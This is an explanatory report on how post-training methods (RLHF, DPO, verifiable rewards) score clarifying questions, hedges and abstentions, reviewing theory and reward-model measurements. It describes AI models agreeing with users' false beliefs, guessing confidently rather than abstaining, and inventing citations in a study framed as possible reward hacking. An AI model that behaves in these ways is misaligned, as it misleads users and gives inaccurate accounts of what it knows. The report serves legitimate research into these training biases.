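# Does training reward dialogue models for asking questions and expressing uncertainty?

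## How dialogue models are trained, and what asking and hedging are for

A dialogue model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to converse with people. In the later stages of training, a person, another model or an automatic check scores each response, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Users often leave out information that a good reply depends on, and the models' knowledge has gaps, so the best reply is sometimes a question or an admission of doubt. Some researchers suspect that the scoring discourages such replies and favours agreement and fluent direct answers. Whether it does depends on the scoring criteria.

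### From predicting text to answering people

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that this trains the model to continue text, not to follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The model is continuing a list of questions, not asking the user anything.

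Developers next fine-tune the model on example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses. Developers score only its predictions of the responses, so it learns to write replies rather than queries. When asked for the capital of France, it now answers "Paris". OpenAI used about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Lambert. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, was trained on about a million, most of them written by other models.

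In this stage, the model learns by imitating example answers. If those answers rarely ask the user a question, the model presumably will rarely ask one either, and this may be hard to correct in later stages. Reinforcement learning reshapes what a model already does, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". So if a finished model rarely asks questions, its example answers may be part of the reason.

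### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference training makes use of the fact that good answers are often easier to recognise than to write. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one of which a human or AI rater has marked as better. In Anthropic's early work, which Lambert describes, a worker chatted with the model and compared two candidate replies on an eight-point scale. Before training on these ratings, the developers reduced them to which reply was better.

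A response wins if the rater prefers it to the alternative, and Lambert notes that both can be wrong. If a request calls for a clarifying question but both responses guess instead, the rater picks the better guess, and the comparison doesn't show whether the rater would have preferred a question.

To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Each response has a score r, and the chance that one response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores:

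P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change these chances, so the scores show which of two replies is more likely to be preferred but not whether either is good enough.

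A reward model is a language model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to assign high probability to the raters' choices by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all pairs. It can then score any response, including ones no rater has seen.

The raters may be people or models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences have little noise but more bias. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a bias towards confident prose would remain if the same AI rater applied it to every pair.

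### The objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The dialogue model generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the dialogue model towards what scored well. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, because a reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was trained on. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it in this form:

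maximise: expected reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each response has one probability under the trained model and another under the starting model. The divergence is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, averaged over the responses the trained model produces. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and grows large if the trained model now often gives responses that the starting model almost never gave.

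In the rest of this report, the parameter β sets the strength of optimisation. A larger β weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, so training changes the model more to increase reward. Many authors, including Lambert, multiply the KL term by β instead, so their β is the inverse of this one.

The best possible solution multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose that for some prompt the starting model asks a clarifying question 20% of the time and answers directly 80% of the time, and that the reward model scores the direct answer one point higher. The probability of asking the question falls to about 8% with β = 1 and about 1% with β = 3. If the question scored one point higher instead, its probability would rise to about 40% and 83%, respectively. Whether the question becomes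 more or less likely therefore depends only on which reply scores higher.

In the usual set-up, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the model's response does not determine what comes next. As Lambert explains, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode. A clarifying question therefore gets its score before anyone has answered it, and a rater can only imagine the better reply it would have led to. Developers can extend the method to whole conversations, so that the later reply can count too.

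### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, runs the solution above backwards. If the best model is the starting model reweighted by reward, then the reward of a response can be read off from how much its probability has changed:

r = (1/β) × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

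Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ((1/β) × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and each log-ratio compares the response's probability under the trained and starting models. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The trained model picks up any bias in the pairs, just as it would through a reward model.

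DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, with the rejected one falling further. Lambert reports a suggestion that the lost probability goes to behaviour that appears in neither. If that is right, DPO could change how often a model asks questions even when the dataset contains none.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the rater's judgement as well. Lambert's example is a prompt for the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the reward depends on whether the generated code passes a set of tests. As Wang and colleagues say, the method suits mathematics and programming because correctness there does not depend on opinion. A common algorithm for this stage, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to one prompt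 and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Under a simple check like this, saying "I don't know" or asking the user a question earns the same reward as giving a wrong number. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, because the rewards are harder to game and they want the model to explore. In the notation above, this means β is infinite.

A rubric is a middle ground between the rater and the checker. It is a list of criteria written for one particular prompt, which a language model uses to grade the response. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The first criterion, tagged as a hard rule, is that the response includes exactly five distinct artifacts. A reply that asked which cultures the museum's collection already covers, instead of listing artifacts, would fail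 this criterion even if the question was sensible.

Developers combine these methods in different ways. Work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why*. DeepSeek-R1, the model that made RLVR popular, had a final training stage that combined verifiable rewards with scores from preference-trained reward models. It can be hard to tell which reward produced a given habit in a finished product.

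### Missing facts about the user and about the world

A model can lack two different things. One is a fact about the user, which the user can supply in answer to a short question. For example, someone might write "recommend a laptop" without giving a budget. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a pasta recipe, where a model that doesn't know the user's diet, favourite sauces or preferred cooking methods can only offer something generic.

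Suppose someone asks how many people lived in a certain village in 1340. The missing fact is about the world, and asking the user won't help because they don't know it either. If the model has some evidence, it should hedge, which means answering in words that signal doubt ("probably around 300, though no count survives"). If it has no evidence, or if no answer exists, it should abstain, which means declining to answer.

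A clarifying question asks what the user meant or requests a detail that the task needs. A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood ("And how did the interview go?"), and a model can ask many of these without finding out the budget. Over-asking means asking when the request already contains what a good answer needs. Even when a needed detail is missing, a question isn't always the best response. For the laptop, naming one good machine at each of two prices might serve as well.

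Hedges are judged by calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Calibration is measured over many answers, so a single wrong answer does not show that a model is poorly calibrated. Good calibration also does not guarantee useful hedges. A model that is right half the time and attaches "50% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges do not help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

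Sycophancy is a different failure, in which the model endorses the user's stated or implied view when that view is false or unsound. The view can be explicit ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied by a question, as in Shapira and colleagues' example of a user who asks why so-called experts lie about the climate. They count only agreement with a false view that the user has signalled, not errors that the model would have made anyway. A model can hedge while agreeing with a false view, so frequent hedging is not evidence that it avoids sycophancy.

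### What it would mean for training to reward these replies

When a clarifying question, a hedge or an abstention is the better reply to a prompt, does it score higher than the confident direct answer the model would otherwise give? Training will tend to make such replies more common if they score higher and rarer if they score lower.

There is no reason to expect the same answer for every kind of training. The score may come from human raters, AI raters or an automatic checker, and it may cover one response or a whole conversation. A human rater may value a well-placed question that a checker for final answers would score as zero, and a score for the whole conversation can credit a question for the better reply it made possible. Biases in the score also need different remedies. Shapira and colleagues observe that a bias in a learned reward reflects the preferences of the people who supplied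 the labels, whereas a bias in an automatic check means that somebody specified the check badly. So even if preference training makes models ask less, as Andukuri and colleagues claim from earlier work, that would not by itself tell us anything about training with an automatic checker (RLVR).

Asking or hedging more is not better in itself. Andukuri and colleagues warn that a model trained only to ask good questions may lose the ability to respond and simply keep asking. Similarly, a model that hedges on the capital of France is casting doubt on an answer it can give reliably, and a user who sees the same caveat on every answer cannot tell which answers deserve it. A count of questions or hedges is therefore of little use unless it separates the prompts that called for them from those that did not.

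## Theory: when maximising reward suppresses questions and doubt

Three theoretical arguments predict that training will make questions and admissions of doubt rarer, each for a different reason. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to raters who tend to prefer one kind of reply. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, blame scoring one reply at a time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame marking schemes that give no credit for "I don't know". Each argument depends on assumptions that may hold for one model's training but not for another's.

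### Training amplifies whatever goes with high reward

The best solution to the RLHF objective reweights responses by e^(β × reward), and Shapira and colleagues work out what this does to any behaviour that one can measure in a response. Let g be a number attached to each response, for example 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem is:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

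Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses to one prompt. It is positive if responses with a high g tend to have a high e^(β × reward), and negative if they tend to have a low one. Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the same responses. Z is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

The theorem holds for any bounded g, meaning one that can't grow without limit. Shapira and colleagues apply it to agreement with false beliefs, but the proof doesn't depend on that choice. We can also set g to 1 for responses that hedge, or for responses that ask a clarifying question. The calculations about hedges below extend their work in this way and do not appear in their paper.

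When g is always 0 or 1, the theorem reduces to a comparison of two groups. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that hedge, and let m be the average of e^(β × reward) within a group. Then:

change in the hedged share = p × (1 − p) × (m for hedged − m for plain) / Z

Suppose the starting model hedges in 40% of its responses to some prompt, every hedged response scores 0, and every plain one scores 1. At β = 1, m is 1 for the hedged responses and e, about 2.72, for the plain ones. Z is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2.72, or about 2.03. The hedged share therefore changes by 0.4 × 0.6 × (1 − 2.72) / 2.03, or about −0.20, which takes it from 40% to about 20%. At β = 2, it falls to about 8%.

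Training can remove hedges even if raters don't object to them, because hedging only has to correlate with something raters score lower. If the hedged responses to a prompt also tend to be vaguer, raters will score them lower for being vague, and training will remove the hedges along with the vagueness.

The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the starting model hedges in half its responses. If it hedged in only 1%, training at β = 1 would lower that share by just 0.6 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that if a model gives the same answer whatever the user believes, training has almost no sycophancy to amplify. Training would reduce hedging most on prompts where the model is about equally likely to hedge or answer plainly, which presumably include many where its evidence is mixed.

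When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the change is roughly β × Cov(g, reward). Its direction then depends only on which group has the higher average reward. In the example, this approximation gives a fall of 2.4 percentage points at β = 0.1, which is almost exactly right. At β = 1 it gives a fall of 24 points, but the true fall is 20.

Average reward can mislead when β is large, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few very high scores in one group reverse the direction of the change. In a version adapted to hedges, plain responses always score 1, while hedged ones score 3 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.15. At β = 1 the hedged share falls from 40% to 32%, as expected from the averages, but at β = 2 it rises to 66%, and nearly all the remaining hedges are ones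 that score 3. So if raters strongly liked a few hedges, perhaps those that explain exactly what is in doubt, strong optimisation could make these common while eliminating the perfunctory ones.

The theorem describes an optimum that real training only approximates. It also treats each prompt separately, as though a model could learn different behaviour for each one. Real models use the same parameters for every prompt, so behaviour that is rewarded on some prompts may well spread to others.

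### How raters' choices become a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace a gap in average reward to the preference pairs. Only mixed pairs, which contain one response from each group, matter for this gap. For each mixed pair, they take the probability P that raters choose the plain response and convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). They call the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the statistic equals the difference in average reward between the groups.

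With the one-point gap in the example above, hedged responses would still win more than a quarter of mixed pairs, but training at β = 1 would halve their share of the model's responses. A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore have a large effect on the model.

Average log-odds can favour hedged responses even when plain ones win more often, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided contests. Suppose that 90% of plain responses each beat a hedged one 60% of the time, and the other 10% are confident blunders that win only 1% of the time. Plain responses then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds is about −0.1, so the hedged responses have a slightly higher average reward. This higher average keeps the hedged share from falling only when optimisation is very weak. By β = 1, training has almost eliminated the blunders, the other plain responses have gained share,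 and the hedged share has fallen from 40% to 33%.

Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. For example, raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses in which choices don't fit the model and the statistic gives the wrong direction. They also prove that the statistic still gives the right direction if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

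Shapira and colleagues consider two explanations for why raters would lean towards agreement. A rater may find an agreeing response more supportive even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and favour what sounds true. They conjecture, but don't test, that if the second explanation matters much, the lean should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Neither explanation applies neatly to hedges, so finding out whether raters lean against them requires measurements of preference data, which the next section covers.

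The theory also suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it:

penalty = (1/β) × log(m for agreeing / m for correcting)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the hedging example, the same formula gives a penalty of one point on every plain response, which cancels the gap and keeps the hedged share at 40%. "No more than before" is a reasonable target for agreement with false beliefs but a poor one for hedges, since 40% could be far too high for a question the model can answer and far too low for one it can't. The penalty also needs a reliable detector of the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply their views, so a detector will make mistakes, which the model may learn to exploit during training.

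### A test on users' false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took prompts from an existing test of sycophancy built on trivia questions and common misconceptions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to correct it. They scored all 128 with open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons.

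Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimisation, using best-of-N selection instead of training. Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so raising N has much the same effect as raising β. In the hedging example, best-of-N returns a hedge only if all N responses hedge, so the share of hedges falls from 40% to 16% with N = 2 and to under 3% with N = 4.

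As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The responses used to sort the prompts came from different models than those used for selection, so the sorting did not guarantee this result. Across the full set of prompts, the starting model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

All the reward models were small compared with deployed systems. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge a confound. The instruction for agreeing responses told the model not to admit that the user might be wrong, so these responses may also have been more assertive and less hedged. Part of the measured gap could be a preference for that style, which would be evidence that hedging itself lowers reward, but the experiment can't separate this from a preference for agreement.

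On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user. This matters for a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, which calls sycophancy "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on preferences. Cheng argues that the quality of a response depends on many things at once, and that recording only which of two responses is preferred discards most of this information. On this account, the reward model learns to reward agreement because it is a simple surface feature that tends to go with perceived quality.

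If the comparison format were at fault, agreement should have scored higher on most prompts that contain a false belief, but it did so on only a minority. The bias statistic in Shapira and colleagues' theory can also be positive or negative. Cheng has a point that more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theory derives the bias for a reward model with unlimited data. But raters with the opposite bias would change its direction, and a penalty on agreement could too.

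### Scoring one reply at a time

The benefit of a clarifying question comes later in the conversation. Suppose a request has two possible readings, one 60% likely and the other 40%, and an answer scores 1 if it fits what the user meant and 0 otherwise. Guessing the likelier reading scores 0.6 on average. Asking first and then answering scores 1 − c, where c is how much the extra turn inconveniences the user. Asking is therefore better whenever c is below 0.4.

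The question earns this only if the next turn counts towards the score. If scoring stops after the first reply, the question earns 0 because it has not yet helped anyone. Guessing then scores higher, however small c is.

The scoring rule can determine whether training makes questions more or less common. If a starting model asks a question in 20% of its responses to this request, training at β = 3 lowers that rate to about 4% when only the first reply counts. When the whole exchange counts and c is 0.1, the same training raises the rate from 20% to about 38%.

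Herlihy and colleagues argue that RLHF maximises the average value of a single reply, given the request and the goal behind it. Users, however, care about the value of the whole conversation, including how they answer the model and what it does with their answers. They call a model trained to maximise single-reply value myopic, because it favours replies with immediate value.

Herlihy and colleagues add that the raters are not the users. Someone rating replies to "recommend a film" has to guess what the person wanted and doesn't bear the same burdens as the user. They cite evidence that annotators like longer and more detailed responses than users do. A long reply that covers every possible interpretation of the request may win the comparison even though the user would have to read through it all.

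A reply that answers both readings at once is the main alternative to asking a question. In the example, it earns 1 − d in the first turn, where d is the penalty for making the user read a longer answer. Scoring one reply at a time will therefore favour it over a question, which is correct when d is smaller than c but not when d is larger.

The argument depends on how raters score questions. A rater who imagined the rest of the conversation could give the question the 0.9 it deserves, and scoring a single reply would then do no harm. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that raters instead see any attempt at an answer, even a wrong or long-winded one, as more helpful than a question. They also conjecture that the requests used in training are clearer than those of real users, so raters rarely see a case that calls for a question.

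Their experiments examine how trained models behave, not why training produces that behaviour. They used a language model to classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. More than 23% of the requests, such as one for places to park near 72nd Street, lacked details needed for a good answer. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

Herlihy and colleagues then built a two-step film recommendation task. A simulated user wanted a film that met up to four conditions but mentioned only some of them in the request. If the model asked about a condition, the user revealed it. Each recommendation was scored by the share of conditions it met. Replies that began with a question scored zero at the first step but much higher than direct answers at the second, especially when the request had mentioned at most one condition. Replies that covered several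 possibilities scored worse than direct answers because many of the films they listed were irrelevant. The questions were also the shortest replies. When the request was very vague, direct answers were the longest because GPT-4 added explanations and extra films.

GPT-4 could ask useful questions when told to. When instructed to ask only if important details were missing, and otherwise to answer, it scored higher on vague requests and still answered complete ones directly. So it could spot vague requests, but made little use of that ability by default.

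This fits the single-turn explanation, but also others. Herlihy and colleagues changed only the instructions, not the training, so GPT-4 may equally have learned the habit from the example answers used in fine-tuning. Experiments that train a model on the value of later turns test the explanation more directly, and a later section describes several.

The simulated users were also unusually patient. They always answered, and the film scores included no penalty for the effort of answering. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users may refuse, give up or not know. If 30% of users leave when asked a question in the example with two readings, asking earns about 0.7 minus the penalty for the extra turn. This beats guessing only if the penalty is below 0.1. When one reading has a 95% chance of being right, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.05, even with perfectly patient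 users.

### Right-or-wrong marking

Many tests of language models award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model maximising its expected score should therefore never abstain. Their proof assumes only that there are finitely many possible answers and that one of them is right, so at least one must have some chance of success. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

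Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, so students benefit from filling in every blank. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

The guesses start in pretraining. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This holds even if the text has no errors and contains many examples of people saying they don't know. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but right-or-wrong marking doesn't reward abstaining.

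Right-or-wrong marking discourages both abstaining and asking clarifying questions, because a question scores no better than an abstention. It puts no direct pressure on hedging, since a checker that extracts the final answer will give "probably 77" the same mark as "77". If hedges become rarer under RLVR, something else must be the cause, for instance the reasoning style that happens to produce correct answers.

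Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compare models. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so these benchmarks indirectly favour models that guess. Developers can resist this pressure. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which was wrong more than three quarters of the time.

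In RLVR the pressure to guess is direct, because the score an answer receives is the reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes this direct pressure from the indirect kind and also narrows the argument about guessing. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right 25% of the time, so guessing beats abstaining even when the model has no information about the answer. When the model has to produce the answer itself, guessing has an advantage only if the model has some information about it.

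The proof still covers open-ended questions, but the incentive to guess on them can be too weak to matter. Suppose that GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to one prompt, samples eight guesses at a birthday, each with a 1/365 chance of being right. In about 98% of such groups, every guess scores 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Over a very large training set, occasional correct guesses would still reinforce guessing, since an abstention never scores. But most of the pressure to guess will come from questions on which guesses often succeed.

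### Penalties for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to take marks off for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with chance p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold t and set L to t/(1 − t). Answering is better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

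Multiplying by 1 − t gives p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 70% it would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) Awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error gives the same incentive. Ordinary right-or-wrong marking is the case t = 0.

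No single confidence threshold for answering suits every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to guess or abstain. In the extreme case, where errors are penalised and right answers earn no credit, a model would do best to abstain unless it was certain. Cheng's proposal to train mainly on what is wrong with a response has this problem, though Cheng accepts that negative rules alone can't capture helpfulness.

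In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the marking affects a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

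For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Many users would welcome that trade, but measured by accuracy alone it is a ten-point loss. Accuracy also fell for the other three models. When each error was penalised by one point, the safeguard raised all four models' scores. It also raised them when the question stated the marking scheme, including when that scheme had no penalty. In that case, the model used the second answer to choose its best guess instead of abstaining.

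The stated schemes also showed how overconfident the models were. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The experiment, which involved no training, shows that accuracy gives a developer a reason to reject a safeguard, but it does not show how much of the models' guessing comes from such decisions.

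There is less evidence from training itself. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR. A moderate reward substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. If the argument about guessing is right, changing the reward for abstaining should change the model's behaviour, as it did here. The balance between accuracy and errors depended on the size of the reward, so a developer still has to decide how much an error matters.

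*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives more mixed support. Naboulsi points out that the theory attributes false answers to both ignorance and incentives but doesn't separate the two empirically. The study put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training, asking for sources that were well known, obscure but real, or nonexistent. Invented citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained models to 56.7% in those with further training. A simple scorer trained only on the surface features of citations, with no check that the sources existed, rated the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, because it contained more citations.

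The rise looks like the result of training with a grader who doesn't check sources. But Naboulsi predicted, before collecting any data, that it would be largest on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting, and it wasn't. The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, though adding three more models didn't change the result. Naboulsi also notes that trained models may invent sources simply because they follow instructions and the prompt asked for sources. The study did not vary the reward, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

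Kalai and colleagues sort every reply into right, wrong or abstaining, and they concede that this leaves no place for a phrase like "I would guess". Their definition of an error also depends only on the prompt and the reply, so it doesn't account for what the user meant. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, a reply about mobiles may fit the wording of the question but be useless to them. Raising the reward for "I don't know" wouldn't help there, since the model could find out what they meant by asking.

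## What preference data and reward models favour

Training makes hedges and questions rarer only if they score lower than the replies they compete with. Researchers have checked this in raters' choices in preference pairs and in the scores from trained reward models. Most measurements show a preference against hedging. The preference for agreement varies a lot between datasets, and there is little evidence about clarifying questions.

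### An early measurement

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied both preference data and reward models. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" They built the replies from 30 phrases that language models often use. Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of almost six points between plain and hedged phrases means that the plain one would win more than 99% of the time.

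However, the model scored only fragments, such as "I think it's" with no city after it, as if they were whole responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such scores. It tested a reward model built to score unfinished text on "It is Rome", the answer to a question about Italy's capital. The score fell over the opening words and rose sharply once "Rome" appeared. All of Zhou and colleagues' fragments lacked an answer, so this effect can't explain the whole gap between their scores. But the confident phrases also scored three points below the plain ones, which suggests that extra words before the answer lower the score whatever they express.

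The raters' own choices showed a much weaker pattern, with a slight bias against hedging and none towards confident wording. Zhou and colleagues searched the four datasets used to train the reward model, three labelled by people and one synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

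Raters' small dislike of hedged texts may be a reaction to wrong answers rather than to the hedging itself. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models to state their certainty on exam questions, 53% of the confidently worded answers were right, but only 32% of the hedged ones. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters who cared only about accuracy would have rejected them more often too. A test of whether raters dislike hedging itself has to keep the answer the same and change only the hedge.

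### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five open reward models. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The other four were newer and much stronger, and one led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The questions came from four benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems), PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks). Each answer had two versions, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X."

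Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four possible replies like this, from best to worst:

1. correct, stated plainly
2. correct, with a hedge
3. wrong, with a hedge
4. wrong, stated plainly

Made-up scores show why the order matters. Suppose a plain right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, a hedged wrong answer 0.2 and a plain wrong answer 0. A dialogue model with probability p of being right scores p on average by answering plainly and 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, by hedging. Hedging scores higher when p is below 0.5, so training would teach the model to hedge when it is probably wrong.

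If the last two scores are swapped, so that a plain wrong answer earns 0.2 and a hedged wrong answer earns 0, answering plainly earns 0.2 + 0.8p on average and hedging earns 0.8p. Plain answers then score higher at every level of confidence, so training gives the model no incentive to hedge.

All five reward models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, the reverse of the desired order. Averaged over the four benchmarks, each model scored the hedged version higher only 5% to 34% of the time, depending on the model. On school maths, the top-ranked model did so in only 0.7% of cases. The one exception among the twenty combinations of model and benchmark was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

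The models also often scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often they scored it above a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9 points for the OpenAssistant model to 31 for the smallest of the newer models. The OpenAssistant model had less room to drop because it picked the correct answer only about half the time even without hedges.

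The preference for plain answers is partly correct. The ranking places a plain correct answer above a hedged correct one, and the four newer models scored them in that order in 85–100% of cases where they could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The models err when they score a plain wrong answer above either its hedged version or a hedged correct answer.

The ranking also assumes that the reward model can recognise a right answer. When it can't, favouring the hedged version would be reasonable, but most of the models didn't. On MMLU, the top-ranked model scored the plain version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time where it didn't. The AllenAI model did better on PlausibleQA, where it favoured the plain version 85% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 24%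 when it didn't. So a reward model can learn to favour hedges where it is unreliable.

The models may have penalised the hedged sentence partly for its length. It is seven words longer than the plain one, and the four newer models tend to score wordier answers lower. On GSM8K, for example, one of them picked a correct solution over a wrong one 85% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but 71% when it was padded. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* likewise reports a higher final score for "Rome" than for "It is Rome". The test also used a single, rather generic hedge, and a reply that explained what was uncertain might have scored differently.

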